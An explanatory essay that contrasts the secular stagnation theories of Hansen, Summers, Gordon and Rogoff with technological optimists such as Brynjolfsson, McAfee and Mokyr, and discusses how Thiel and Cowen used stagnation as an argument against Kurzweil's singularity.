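The Harvard economist Alvin Hansen set out the theory in a speech in December 1938, just after the United States' second sharp recession within a decade. Conversable Economist's *Secular Stagnation Back to Alvin Hansen* (2013) quotes the speech at length. Hansen argued that the economy had never come near full employment without heavy investment, which came from inventions, new territory and population growth. The frontier had closed and population growth was slowing. Hansen estimated that population growth had accounted for about 60% of American capital formation in the late nineteenth century, a figure that Milan Singh repeats in *Larry Summers isn't worried about secular stagnation anymore*. Only inventions were left, and Hansen could see none big enough to absorb much capital. He expected "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which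 feed on themselves".

Hansen valued inventions because they lead to investment. Building a railway puts people to work, and he thought the economy lacked this kind of spending. Gordon is interested in how much more an hour of work produces once the trains are running. Some inventions raise productivity but reduce investment. Hansen worried about these "capital-saving inventions", which let firms produce more with less equipment.

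His forecast failed. The Second World War and the baby boom brought a surge of spending, and by the late 1960s unemployment was below 5%. He had also misjudged the technology of his own decade, which advanced rapidly during the Depression despite weak demand. Alexander Field, whose productivity estimates Cowen used, found that Americans produced at least a third more in 1941 than in 1929, with about the same number of workers and about the same capital.

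### The interest rate that central banks could not reach

Economists used Hansen's phrase less and less after 1950, according to Backhouse and Boianovsky in *Secular stagnation*. Summers revived it at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) conference on 8 November 2013 and gave a fuller account in *Reflections on Secular Stagnation* (2015), where he compared the financial crisis to a power cut. Once the power is back, production should recover quickly and even overshoot as firms restock. Yet the financial system had been working again for more than five years, and output had still not caught up with its old path. Summers also pointed to the years before the crisis. Between 2003 and 2007 the United States had cheap credit, tax cuts, a war and an enormous housing bubble, but the economy did not overheat. He concluded that demand had already been weak and that the bubble had hidden this weakness.

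His explanation depends on the balance between saving and investment. When households save part of their income, somebody else has to borrow and spend that money, or firms cannot sell everything they make. Normally, if people want to save more than firms want to invest, the interest rate falls until the two amounts match. The rate that matters is the real rate, which is the stated rate minus inflation. But central banks cannot push the stated rate far below zero, because savers would switch to cash. With inflation at 2%, the real rate therefore cannot go much below −2%. In the 2013 speech, excerpted in Quartz's *Larry Summers just confirmed that the world still has to pay attention*, Summers asks his audience to suppose that full employment had come to require a real rate of −2% or −3%.

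Take an imaginary economy that can produce $1,000 billion a year with everyone at work. At that income and a real interest rate of r percent, in billions of dollars:

desired saving = 200 + 10r

desired investment = 140 − 10r

Saving and investment are equal at r = −3, when both are $170 billion. If the rate can fall only to −2, households try to save $180 billion while firms invest $160 billion, and $20 billion of output goes unsold. Firms cut production, and incomes fall. Suppose that households save 40 cents less for every dollar of income they lose. Saving then falls to $160 billion, equal to investment, when income has fallen by $50 billion. Output stays at $950 billion, 5% below capacity.

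| Change to the example | Lowest real rate | Excess saving at full capacity ($bn) | Output ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (inflation at 2%) | −2% | 20 | 950 |
| Inflation falls to 1% | −1% | 40 | 900 |
| Inflation rises to 3% | −3% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Government borrows and spends 20 | −2% | 0 | 1,000 |
| A new industry adds 20 to investment | −2% | 0 | 1,000 |

The second row shows why Summers feared falling inflation. A slump tends to lower inflation, which raises the lowest possible real rate and deepens the slump. The last row shows the effect of the new industry Hansen hoped for. Better technology would not help if it left spending unchanged. If this economy could produce $1,050 billion, it would still sell only $950 billion, and the gap would double.

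Summers listed several reasons why the balancing rate might have fallen. The workforce was growing more slowly, rising inequality gave more income to people who save much of it, and developing countries were building up large reserves. Equipment such as computers had also become much cheaper, so firms needed to borrow less to buy it. He compared Sony, which had factories and tens of thousands of employees and was worth $18 billion, with Snapchat, which investors were about to value at $19 billion although its staff and machines would have fitted in his lecture room. Eichengreen (2015), in *Secular Stagnation*, compared four explanations and judged that economic history gives most support to the one based on cheaper equipment. If he is right, fast progress in computing helped cause secular stagnation, which is nearly the reverse of Cowen's thesis.

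### Telling weak demand from slow innovation

The two theories make different predictions about some statistics and similar predictions about others.

| | Weak demand | Slow innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | High, or hidden because people stop looking for work | Normal |
| Inflation | Low and falling | Normal, or high if spending outruns capacity |
| Real interest rates | Very low | Low |
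| Investment | Low, for lack of customers | Low, for lack of new machines worth buying |
| Gap between actual and potential output | Large and lasting | Small, because potential itself grows slowly |
| Remedy | Public spending, or a higher inflation target | Research, education, deregulation |

Both theories fit the low interest rates and low investment of the 2010s, which is one reason people confused them. Inflation is more useful for telling them apart. Summers applied a rule from introductory economics: if people buy fewer apples and the price falls, demand has probably dropped, whereas a poor harvest would have raised the price. Expected inflation in the United States was lower than at any time since 1950, and much of the industrial world was close to deflation, which a pure shortage of supply does not explain.

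In *Secular Stagnation: A Supply-Side View* (2015), Gordon used unemployment and the output gap to support a supply-side explanation of slow growth. He called 1938 and 2015 mirror images, because productivity was growing fast and demand was too weak when Hansen wrote in 1938, while in 2015 the output gap was small and productivity was hardly growing. Over the five years to the autumn of 2014, output grew by only 2.4% a year, yet unemployment fell from 10% to 6%. He reasoned that potential output must have been growing much more slowly than 2.4% a year for such modest growth to reduce unemployment so quickly.

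That argument is good but incomplete. Gordon acknowledged elsewhere that the share of working-age Americans with a job had barely risen since the recession because so many people had left the labour force. Some were retiring anyway, but others may have given up because there was no work. Summers added that the output gap had narrowed only because forecasters kept lowering their estimates of potential output. Economists who get used to a long slump can therefore mistake it for a supply problem.

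The theories also overlap because each condition can cause the other. Suppose an economy needs $3 of capital for each $1 of yearly output. It must add capital worth 9% of output each year to grow by 3%, but only 4.5% to grow by 1.5%. If slower innovation reduced growth from 3% to 1.5%, investment spending would therefore fall by 4.5% of output, and demand would fall short unless other spending replaced it. Gordon thought this was happening. Net investment had dropped from 3.8% of the private capital stock in 2000–2001 to 1.0% in 2013. Conversely, firms in a slump invest less, and people who are out of work for years lose skills or stop looking for jobs. Storm's *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth* goes further and attributes the productivity slowdown itself to weak demand.

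Writers have long mixed the demand and supply explanations of slow growth. Cowen noticed this when he reread a 1945 attack on Hansen by George Terborgh, and wondered in Marginal Revolution's *George Terborgh's The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (2014) whether it was "insight or misunderstanding". Mixing them may offer insight as a description of the economy, but it is less helpful for choosing a policy, because measures that add only to supply do nothing for an economy short of customers, and extra government borrowing is riskier if growth will stay slow anyway. Gordon calculated that slower growth would raise federal debt in 2024 to 87% of GDP, compared with the official projection of 78%.

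### Productivity slowed before the crisis

The timing of the slowdown is a better test of whether weak demand caused it. The economist John Fernald found that growth in both labour productivity and TFP slowed before the recession that began at the end of 2007. DeLong (2014), in *Potential output total factor productivity since 2000*, quotes his conclusion that disruptions during or after the recession therefore could not have been the cause. Fernald also compared industries and states, and found that the housing and finance bubble could not explain the slowdown either. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily, as if a temporary boost from computers had worn off. DeLong, who had resisted this reading, wrote that he was "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" changing his mind about technological change.

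Tables that split the record at 2007, such as those from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, make the slowdown seem to start with the crisis. Gordon splits his series at 2004. TFP growth falls from 1.43% a year in 1996–2004 to 0.54% in 2004–2014, almost exactly its rate in 1972–1996.

Fernald's dating is also a problem for Summers's explanation, even though Summers thought demand had been weak for longer. Summers held that the bubble supplied enough spending for the economy to perform adequately between 2003 and 2007. Productivity growth slowed anyway, so weak demand is unlikely to have started the slowdown, though it could have prolonged it. Fernald estimated that by 2013 lower potential output accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between output and its pre-recession trend, which leaves about a quarter that weak demand could explain.

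### The Oxford Union debate

Some economists blamed neither technology nor a permanent excess of saving. On 9 November 2012 the Oxford Union debated whether the growth crisis was the result of "decades of technological stagnation in a risk-averse society". Thiel and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that it was, according to the Oxford Martin School's event page for *The Innovation Enigma* (2012). Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist who had studied centuries of financial crises, and Mark Shuttleworth, the founder of the Ubuntu software project, opposed them.

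Rogoff described his exchange with Kasparov and Thiel in *Innovation crisis or financial crisis?* (2012). Kasparov asked what the iPhone 5 really added to human capabilities, and said that most of the science behind modern computing dated from the 1970s or earlier. Thiel said that low interest rates and government stimulus addressed the wrong problem and could do serious harm. Rogoff replied that unemployment, house prices and debt were all following the usual pattern after a deep banking crisis. He accepted that the crisis could do lasting damage, because a credit squeeze hits small firms and start-ups hardest, and many of the best ideas come from them. He could imagine growth running a percentage point below normal for another decade.

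Rogoff later called this pattern a debt supercycle. Rising asset prices give borrowers more collateral, so they borrow more and push prices higher still. After the crash the process reverses, and households and banks spend years repairing their finances. Demand is weak here too, but only until the debts are under control. In *Debt supercycle, not secular stagnation* he therefore recommended writing down bad debts and allowing higher inflation for a while. He objected that population ageing was too gradual to explain a sudden housing crash.

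In *Financial Crisis or Innovation Crisis*, Mees suggested that both sides could be right, because a housing boom draws workers into construction and local services, where technology advances slowly. The idea is plausible, but Fernald's comparison of states is evidence against it being the main cause.

Rogoff's account explains the lost jobs better than the slow growth in productivity. Unemployment was back to 4.7% by the end of 2016, much as he would have expected, but output per hour kept growing slowly until 2019, twelve years after the crisis began. The job losses and the slow productivity growth can have different causes, so neither Rogoff's slow repair of balance sheets nor Thiel's slow innovation has to explain both.

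### Inflation, higher rates and the AI investment boom

In 2015 Summers had called secular stagnation the great economic challenge of the next twenty years, but it lasted only about six more. The US government spent some $5 trillion on pandemic relief, inflation surged after 2021, and by 2024 the Federal Reserve's interest rate was above 5%. Summers told Singh that secular stagnation was "not the right paradigm now", pointing to excessive stimulus, new investment in green energy and more resilient supply chains, and prospective investment in AI. By early 2025 he put the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, at around 4.5%. Angeloni (2025), in *The End of Secular Stagnation*, translates that into a real rate of 1.5% to 2%.

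Rogoff (2024), in *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation*, wonders whether the idea of secular stagnation has been "greatly overblown". He notes that the real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by almost 3.5 percentage points between June 2007 and November 2012, far too fast for ageing or slow productivity growth to explain. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, takes the opposite view, and Singh quotes him as seeing "higher rates as an interlude". Rachel (2025), in *What next for r\*?*, takes a position between them and estimates a real neutral rate of 0% to 1.2% for safe assets in advanced economies. He thinks AI might add about a percentage point over five years, but that returning to the levels before the financial crisis would take several such shocks at once.

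AI now looks very much like the giant new industry Hansen was waiting for. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment between 2025 and 2032, averaging 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than in the railway, highway or telecoms booms. At the IMF's meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, central bankers complained of too much demand for capital, the reverse of their worry after 2008. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said AI investment was clearly affecting demand before supply, according to a Reuters story summarised in 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026).

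The economy outside the AI boom is weaker. Excluding AI-related spending, American business investment is below its recent peak, as Menzie Chinn shows in Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026). In August the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reported that falling housing investment was offsetting the upward pressure on interest rates from data centres. *Sul rialzo dei tassi l'Ia non ci salverà*, in the Italian newspaper Domani, warned that the old shortage of demand could return if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

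Summers's mechanism has therefore held up better than his forecast. More government borrowing and a new industry raised interest rates, as they would in the numerical example. But a theory that allows stagnation to end whenever spending picks up is hard to refute, and it was little help in predicting when that would happen. High interest rates are also poor evidence that technological progress has sped up. Building a data centre adds to demand whether or not the centre ever makes anyone more productive. Chinn, in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), doubts that high real rates reliably signal fast future growth.

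### Why weak demand does not count against accelerating change

Kurzweil's law is about what technology can do and at what cost. When demand is weak or an economy is recovering from a banking crisis, some of that ability goes unused, but engineers may still be making rapid progress, as they were in the 1930s. Slow innovation across most fields, by contrast, would contradict the law directly.

Thiel's inference from small income gains to slow progress therefore works only if weak demand did not keep those gains small. Fernald's dating of the slowdown helps Thiel's case, because productivity growth slowed while Americans were still spending freely. But it does not prove that progress was slow, since firms may also have been slow to adopt existing inventions. A long enough slump could shrink research budgets and slow technology itself, which would count against accelerating change even though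 the original cause was weak demand.

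## The optimists' case and the debates of 2011 to 2017

Thiel inferred slow technical progress from slow growth in incomes. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same incomes. In *Race Against The Machine* (2012), a summary of their e-book of the previous year, they argued that technology had been improving so fast that many workers could not keep up. They called this the Great Restructuring, in answer to Cowen's Great Stagnation.

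### How fast progress could hold wages down

Brynjolfsson and McAfee started from the weak recovery after the financial crisis. By 2010 investment in equipment and software was back to 95% of its peak, but firms were still hiring very few people. They accepted that weak demand was one reason and thought computers were another.

In a PBS broadcast in May 2011, quoted by Econlib (2011), Brynjolfsson used the term "skill-biased technical change" against Cowen. Economists use it for technology that makes some skills more valuable and others less. If a firm buys software that does most of a bookkeeper's routine work, for example, output per hour rises, but the bookkeeper's skills lose value while those of the people who write and manage the software gain. According to econlife's *Is the problem stagnation or education?* (2011), the book also describes a gap between superstars and everyone else,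 since the best product in a digital market can serve millions of customers, and another between people who own capital and people who work for wages.

The theory explains why median income fell behind average income, but not why average income grew more slowly. Kenworthy's figures show that both happened after 1973, but faster technical progress ought to have made average income grow faster.

The earlier period also poses another problem for the theory, because productivity grew faster between 1947 and 1973 than it did afterwards, yet the median family kept up. Brynjolfsson and McAfee answered that workers had once learned the new skills they needed, but American education had since stalled. The United States had fallen from first to tenth in the share of its citizens with a college degree. Gordon and Cowen also thought that education had stopped contributing as it once had.

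### The second half of the chessboard

Brynjolfsson and McAfee took their best-known image, rice on a chessboard, from Kurzweil. In the old story, the inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the harvest of a large field. After all 64 he owes 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, a pile bigger than Mount Everest. Steady doubling looks unremarkable for a long time and then produces enormous numbers.

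The book also calculates when computing reached the middle of the board (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2011). In 1958, American statisticians began to count information technology as a category of business investment. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 32 doublings take 48 years, which puts the midpoint in 2006. By this calculation, Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy!, were early products of the second half.

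The date of the midpoint depends heavily on the doubling time. Doubling every year would put it in 1990, and doubling every two years in 2022. Nothing special happens at the midpoint, because the pile grows by the same percentage at every step, and every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together.

The image is more useful as a warning that a long run of improvements, unnoticed outside the field, can end with a machine that does something new. In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of a task that computers could not take over. A few years later Google had a car that could do it.

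But exponential growth in computing power brings only a linear rise in economic benefits if each doubling adds the same amount to what people can do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected each doubling to open up more applications than the last. That may be true, but the chessboard analogy is not evidence for it.

### Innovation as recombination

Their second book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), replies directly to Gordon and Cowen in a passage reprinted in Talking Points Memo's *The Innovation Dilemma*. In what they call the "innovation-as-fruit" view, a great invention brings benefits for a while and is then used up, so growth fades unless another comes along. They prefer to think of innovations as building blocks. Most new ideas combine existing ones, and each new combination becomes a block that others can use.

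Their main example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA for which Kary Mullis won the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Mullis nearly dismissed the idea as too easy because others had already carried out every step. Instagram also combined existing elements, joining photo sharing, which was already popular on Facebook, with smartphones and digital filters. It had more than 30 million users by spring 2012, when Facebook bought it for about $1 billion.

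Digital technology suits this process because software and data cost almost nothing to copy and are not used up when people use them. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of blocks. A hundred blocks make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900.

This is a good argument that inventors won't run out of things to try, but a weaker one that growth will be fast, because somebody still has to find the combinations that work. If engineers can test only a thousand pairs a year, having four times as many to choose from doesn't by itself give them four times as many successes. They may also try the most promising pairs first and leave the less promising ones for later, which is another form of the low-hanging fruit problem. Brynjolfsson and McAfee partly conceded the point when they wrote that growth was being held back by "our inability to process all the new ideas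 fast enough".

### Mokyr's taller ladders

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University, was optimistic for a different reason. He argued that technology makes science easier by giving scientists better instruments, and that science then improves technology, in a continuing cycle. *The Next Age of Invention*, his article in City Journal, gives the example of the barometer, which led to the discovery that air has weight and pressure. This knowledge led to the first steam engines, which worked by atmospheric pressure. Better microscopes later made it possible to discover that germs cause disease.

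A more recent case is X-ray crystallography, a way of working out the structure of molecules. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, says it contributed to the discovery of the structure of DNA and to 29 other projects that won Nobel prizes. Computers have also made it almost free to store and search what other scientists know. In *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, Mokyr (2013) answers Cowen's metaphor of low-hanging fruit: "Technology creates taller and taller ladders", and the higher fruit may be just as juicy.

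If Mokyr is right, the pace of discovery depends on whether scientists' tools improve faster than the remaining discoveries get harder, and he estimated neither rate. Scientists' instruments improved enormously between 1970 and 2010, but productivity growth was slow for most of that time. Mokyr replied that productivity statistics miss much of what technology does, and that AI and gene editing would take time to spread, as steam and electricity had. He also acknowledged that new drugs had "slowed to a trickle", which he blamed on cautious regulators and companies and on fear of lawsuits.

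In 2025 Mokyr received half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying what makes sustained growth through technological progress possible. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products drive out old ones. The committee honoured Mokyr's explanation of how modern growth began, which lends some authority to his account of science and technology but doesn't settle his argument with Gordon about the future.

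### Cowen and Brynjolfsson in 2011

Cowen and Brynjolfsson debated at the Techonomy conference in Tucson in November 2011. In his opening statement, which the magazine Worth published, Cowen said that since 1973 TFP had grown slowly and median income had risen by only about 25%, with no increase since 1997. His grandmother, born in 1905, had seen electricity, flush toilets, cars, radio, television and aeroplanes arrive in her first fifty years, while he had seen the computer and the internet arrive in his 49. He thought health care, schools and energy were getting worse and cancelling out the gains from the technology sector.

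Cowen also tried to discount Brynjolfsson's figures in advance by calling them "productivity gains from firing". Average output per hour can rise when a firm lays off its least productive staff. If nine workers produce $60 an hour each and a tenth produces $30, the average is $57. Dismissing the tenth raises it to $60, a gain of about 5% without any new technology.

In Worth's *Erik Brynjolfsson argues that tech is major driver of economic growth*, Brynjolfsson replied that he saw many of the same symptoms as Cowen but had "a very, very different diagnosis". He said that output per person had doubled about every 35 years for more than a century, and that productivity had grown faster in the past decade than in the 1990s, 1980s or 1970s. He concluded that technology was doing well and that median income was stagnating because the median worker was falling behind.

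The evidence partly supported both men. Layoffs may have inflated the productivity figures for 2009 and 2010, but they cannot explain the whole decade's growth, because output per hour was already rising quickly between 2000 and 2007, before the mass layoffs. Cowen's case was stronger over the long run, since total factor productivity had grown more slowly since 1973 than before.

Arnold Kling, an economist who initially sided with Brynjolfsson, came away with more sympathy for Cowen. On Econlib (2011), he suggested that both could be right because they were measuring different things. Brynjolfsson was describing strong growth in capital per worker, with very unequal gains, while Cowen was describing slow growth in TFP. Kling called growth in capital per worker "doing more with more" and TFP growth "doing more with less".

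Kling's suggestion is logically sound, and it fits the slow years from 1972 to 1996 fairly well. By Gordon's figures, TFP accounted for only about 0.5 percentage points of the 1.4% annual growth in output per hour, and more equipment and better schooling for most of the rest. The suggestion fits the years around the debate less well. Between 2000 and 2007, TFP contributed more to growth in output per hour than extra capital did. After 2007 both contributions fell, so the economy had the slow TFP growth of Cowen's account but no longer the strong investment of Brynjolfsson's.

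Kling added that if statisticians had missed improvements in equipment quality, both men's cases would be stronger, because capital would have grown faster than measured and TFP more slowly. This reasoning holds for imported equipment, but correcting for the quality of American-made equipment also raises output, so TFP growth need not fall.

Capital per worker can grow because engineers have made computers cheaper, which is itself technical progress. Cowen and Brynjolfsson could have agreed on every number up to 2011 and still disagreed about whether computers would later transform health care and education.

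### Gordon against the "techno-optimists"

In February 2013, Gordon and Brynjolfsson spoke one after the other at the TED conference in California, mainly about the future. Gordon's *The death of innovation, the end of growth* (2013) was a short version of his 2012 paper, with four headwinds instead of six. According to a report carried by MacSurfer, he ended by challenging the audience to match the achievements of Edison and Bell.

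Brynjolfsson's *The key to growth?* (2013) describes the economy's troubles as growing pains. He said American factories got the full benefit of electricity only when a second generation of managers redesigned them, and that firms had not yet reorganised around computers. He called the new technology digital, exponential and combinatorial. He also expected large numbers of driverless cars on the roads by 2020, but they were still rare then.

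In the live debate that followed, Gordon asked whether a machine could match the range of things a person can do, since no robot could board a plane in Boston and give a talk in Long Beach. Brynjolfsson replied that machines were most useful when they did things differently from people and worked alongside them. He then asked why shorter working hours would be bad. Gordon answered that early retirement for everyone would make pensions and health care even harder to pay for. He closed by warning that robots would enrich their owners and put other people out of work.

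That warning fits badly with the rest of his case, because output per hour would rise quickly if robots replaced large numbers of workers without reducing output. Mokyr later made the same criticism, arguing that nobody can consistently worry about both mass technological unemployment and stagnant productivity. Brynjolfsson had the opposite difficulty, because his argument required technology to have a large effect on jobs in years when productivity growth was slowing.

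The audience preferred indoor plumbing to the internet by 60% to 40%, but voted overwhelmingly for a future of accelerating progress. The two votes are compatible, since plumbing can be the greater invention even if progress is about to speed up.

McAfee took over from Brynjolfsson in an online debate that The Economist held soon afterwards, and the readers sided with McAfee. Gordon's best point, as Kiesling reports in *Economist Debate on Technological Progress*, was that only about 7% of American consumer spending went on audio, video and computer-related goods and services. Services of all kinds, including rent, doctors, restaurants and haircuts, made up 70%, and recent technology had barely changed many of them. If everything in that 7% became 10% cheaper every year, consumers' purchasing power would rise by only about 0.7% a year. To do more, computers would have to transform the other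 services as well, which McAfee expected them to do over the following decades.

Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, answered the "techno-optimists" at length. He forecast that over the next 25 to 40 years output per hour would grow 1.3% a year, and the disposable income of the bottom 99% would grow 0.2% a year. He argued that innovation had already slowed four decades earlier, so his forecast required only that it not speed up again. Output per hour had grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster in the eight decades before 1972 than in the four decades since.

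Gordon then considered the inventions the optimists were counting on, including small robots, 3-D printing, big data and driverless vehicles, and doubted that they would bring faster growth. He believed that people could foresee technology 50 or even 100 years ahead, and gave historical examples. Mokyr's counterexample was a book about America in 1980 that Fortune published in 1955. Its contributors missed lasers, fibre optics and communication satellites, and the mathematician John von Neumann thought that energy might be free by 1980. Such examples show that some forecasts succeed and others fail, so they are little help in deciding whether to trust Gordon's.

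In lecture slides, Gordon (2021) complained that the MIT pair had ignored the larger part of his forecast. He expected annual growth in living standards to fall from 2.0% to 0.2%, with 1.2 percentage points of the fall coming from the headwinds and 0.6 from slower innovation. The pair, he wrote, had "nothing to say about my 1.2, only about my 0.6".

The complaint is fair as a point about how well most Americans will live, but it doesn't address how fast technology will advance. *No More Growth?*, a response to Gordon's 2012 paper from the think tank ITIF, had already objected that only one of his headwinds, education, could reduce productivity growth. The others affected the number of people at work, the division of income or the amount left after taxes and debt payments. Gordon could therefore be right about disposable incomes even if Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right about the pace of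 technological progress.

DeLong argued in Equitable Growth's *Thinking About Brynjolfsson and McAfee's Second Machine Age* (2014) that the real disagreement about technology came down to how soon computers would take over the work of watching a process and correcting it when something goes wrong. This work had kept people employed after machines took over the heavy lifting. Gordon and Cowen expected the change to take two generations or more, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected it much sooner.

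Productivity figures for the rest of the decade supported Gordon's view. Output per hour in the whole economy grew by 0.97% a year between 2006 and 2016, less than even he had forecast. Brynjolfsson attributed the delay to slow adoption, and he and Gordon later made a bet with each other about how fast productivity would grow in the 2020s.

### Optimism without a singularity

In December 2014 Brynjolfsson and Gordon met again at the Cato Institute, on a panel titled "Stagnation, Singularity, or Something in Between?", according to Equitable Growth's *Cato Institute Conference* (2014). Brynjolfsson's published views fell in between. He and McAfee had used Kurzweil's chessboard analogy without adopting his conclusion. They expected computers to keep improving at their current pace for "at least another decade, and probably more", but did not claim that the growth rate itself would keep rising.

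They also did not describe machines that could take over their own improvement. In 2012 they called computers "lousy general problem solvers" with little creativity, and advised people to race with the machines instead of against them. Their favourite example was a kind of chess tournament, devised by Kasparov, in which people and computers played as a team.

Mokyr was more cautious still. He wrote in 2013, when asked to judge the future from history, that it was "hard to say" whether human minds would merge with computers as Kurzweil predicted, and in 2017 he set the singularity aside as speculative. All three expected technology to raise living standards, as steam and electricity had, and to do so faster than Gordon expected. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought this would take decades.

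## Stagnation as an argument against the singularity

Gordon and Brynjolfsson argued about the future, but neither predicted a singularity. Thiel and Cowen presented the stagnation thesis to people who did, at an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil, Thiel and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence founded it in 2006, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The institute, a research charity, later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Thiel had also helped fund the movement he was arguing with, giving the institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes (2009).

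### Thiel and Cowen at the Singularity Summit

In 2007 Thiel still sounded much like Kurzweil. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview recorded at that year's Summit, he said that several technologies were accelerating very quickly, mostly in computing and biotechnology. He defined the singularity as change so fast that nobody can extrapolate past it, and he declined to put a probability on it. His own talk that year was about investing. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) summarises it as arguing that the only real choice was to bet that the singularity would succeed wildly, presumably because nobody would be left to collect on a bet on doom.

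By the 2009 Summit in New York, Thiel had a different worry, that the singularity would take too long to happen. He listed some possible catastrophes and asked people to raise their hands for the ones that frightened them. The New Atlantis, which reported the talk live, estimated that 10% of the audience feared killer robots, 20% a Middle Eastern war made worse by new technology, and 30% runaway biotechnology. About 30% also raised their hands for a singularity that takes too long, with much laughter and applause, but Thiel was serious and called it perhaps the most dangerous scenario of all.

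Thiel said that real wages had not risen since 1973 and that Americans were working longer hours, though decades earlier they had expected to become rich and work less. He described the financial crisis as a technology crisis. All credit is a claim on the future, so lending is safe only if the expected growth occurs. A country that borrows on the assumption of 3% annual growth expects to be 34% richer after ten years. If it grows by only 1% a year, it will be 10% richer but owe the same debts. Thiel concluded that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

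Some of this was shaky. A reader of the report pointed out that average hours had fallen from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008, and that pay had risen if one counted health insurance and other benefits. The reporter made the more basic objection that borrowing against future growth doesn't produce that growth. Thiel's explanation of the crisis at least fits the order of events, because productivity growth slowed a few years before the crash. But Rogoff explains the crash through debt and house prices, without referring to technology.

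In a 2009 talk, Thiel used stagnation to argue that people needed a singularity, but he left open whether one would happen. The New Atlantis later listed the talk as "making the economic case for the Singularity".

The 2011 Summit met in New York in October, the same month Thiel published "The End of the Future". Thiel's talk was titled "Back to the future" and Cowen's was titled "The Great Stagnation". Cowen also debated the thesis with Michael Vassar, who was the institute's president during the 2009 Summit. Kurzweil spoke about the progress of AI from the early chatbot Eliza to Watson. MIRI links to recordings of all three lectures but not of the debate.

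The argument also circulated among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In 2012 they shared *IMPORTANT!! Francis Fukuyama interviews Peter Thiel* on their mailing list, in which Thiel mentions that Cowen dedicated *The Great Stagnation* to him.

### Acceleration or stagnation

A few years later Thiel mapped the dispute on a glass wall for his interviewer from Comment. The main question was whether people live in an age of acceleration or of stagnation. On the acceleration side, "Exhibit A" was Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Thiel also put most Hollywood science fiction there. Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* depict the same accelerating progress as Kurzweil, but they present it as frightening and give it a worse ending. Thiel put Summers, Cowen and himself on the stagnation side.

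Thiel thought that opinion had moved from about 85/15 in favour of acceleration to about 60/40 in four or five years, and he attributed the shift to the slow recovery after 2008. That was a poor reason to change one's mind about technology, since weak demand or a banking crisis can also slow a recovery. A choice between acceleration and stagnation also leaves out Thiel's own view, which combines the two: computing has advanced quickly while energy and transport have stood still.

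Thiel told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he disagreed with Kurzweil's "accelerating charts", and not only because he was more pessimistic. He also rejected the idea that all anyone has to do is "sit back, eat popcorn, and watch the movie of the future unfold".

This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, whose forecast assumes that millions of engineers go on working and doesn't encourage them to stop. Thiel made a better point in the same conversation, that parents steer their children away from fields with a history of failure, so those fields lose talent and fail again. Kurzweil's law relies on the opposite feedback loop, in which success attracts more investment and spending on computing always grows. If Thiel is right, a technology can also get stuck in a cycle of failure for decades, as he thinks nuclear power did.

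Thiel could doubt that technology was accelerating and still fund the Singularity Institute because, if nothing about the future is automatic, somebody has to pay for such work. He told Reason that he gave to causes with horizons of 20 to 40 years, which are too long for companies, and that these causes were often too unconventional for governments and universities.

### Three claims that share a name

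People who say that stagnation refutes the singularity, and people who deny it, are often talking about different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the institute, gave a talk at the 2007 Summit on "Three Major Schools of Thought" about the singularity. He distinguished accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and Vinge's idea that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours would do. Vinge's idea implies nothing about growth before such minds exist, so productivity figures cannot count for or against it. For the debate about stagnation, a slightly different division is more useful:

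- Technological progress speeds up across the board. This is accelerating change.
- The world economy has grown faster and faster for thousands of years, along a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date.
- AI will become good enough at AI research to set off an intelligence explosion.

### Progress across the board

Stagnation is stronger evidence against accelerating change than against other versions of the singularity idea. If technology as a whole is speeding up, productivity growth should not have been slower after 1970 than before, unless something else held it down for half a century. Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster economic growth was badly wrong.

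Kurzweil's defenders can reply that his charts concern information technology, not GDP. The titles of his Summit talks support this. He spoke on "Exponential progress in information technologies" in 2008 and on the "ubiquity and predictability" of such growth in 2009. Computing could keep getting cheaper while growth in output per hour slowed, since consumers spend little of their money on it.

This reply requires dropping the phrase "across the board". The law then covers only one group of technologies, and anyone who expects the rest of life to change as quickly must also claim that other fields will start to behave like computing. Kurzweil believes this about medicine. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of him, records that forecast as a failure. In 2024 he said that by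 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passed. By the figures Thiel cited, life expectancy for American men had been rising by about 0.19 years per year, so progress against ageing would have to become about five times faster. The comparison is rough because Thiel's figure is for newborns.

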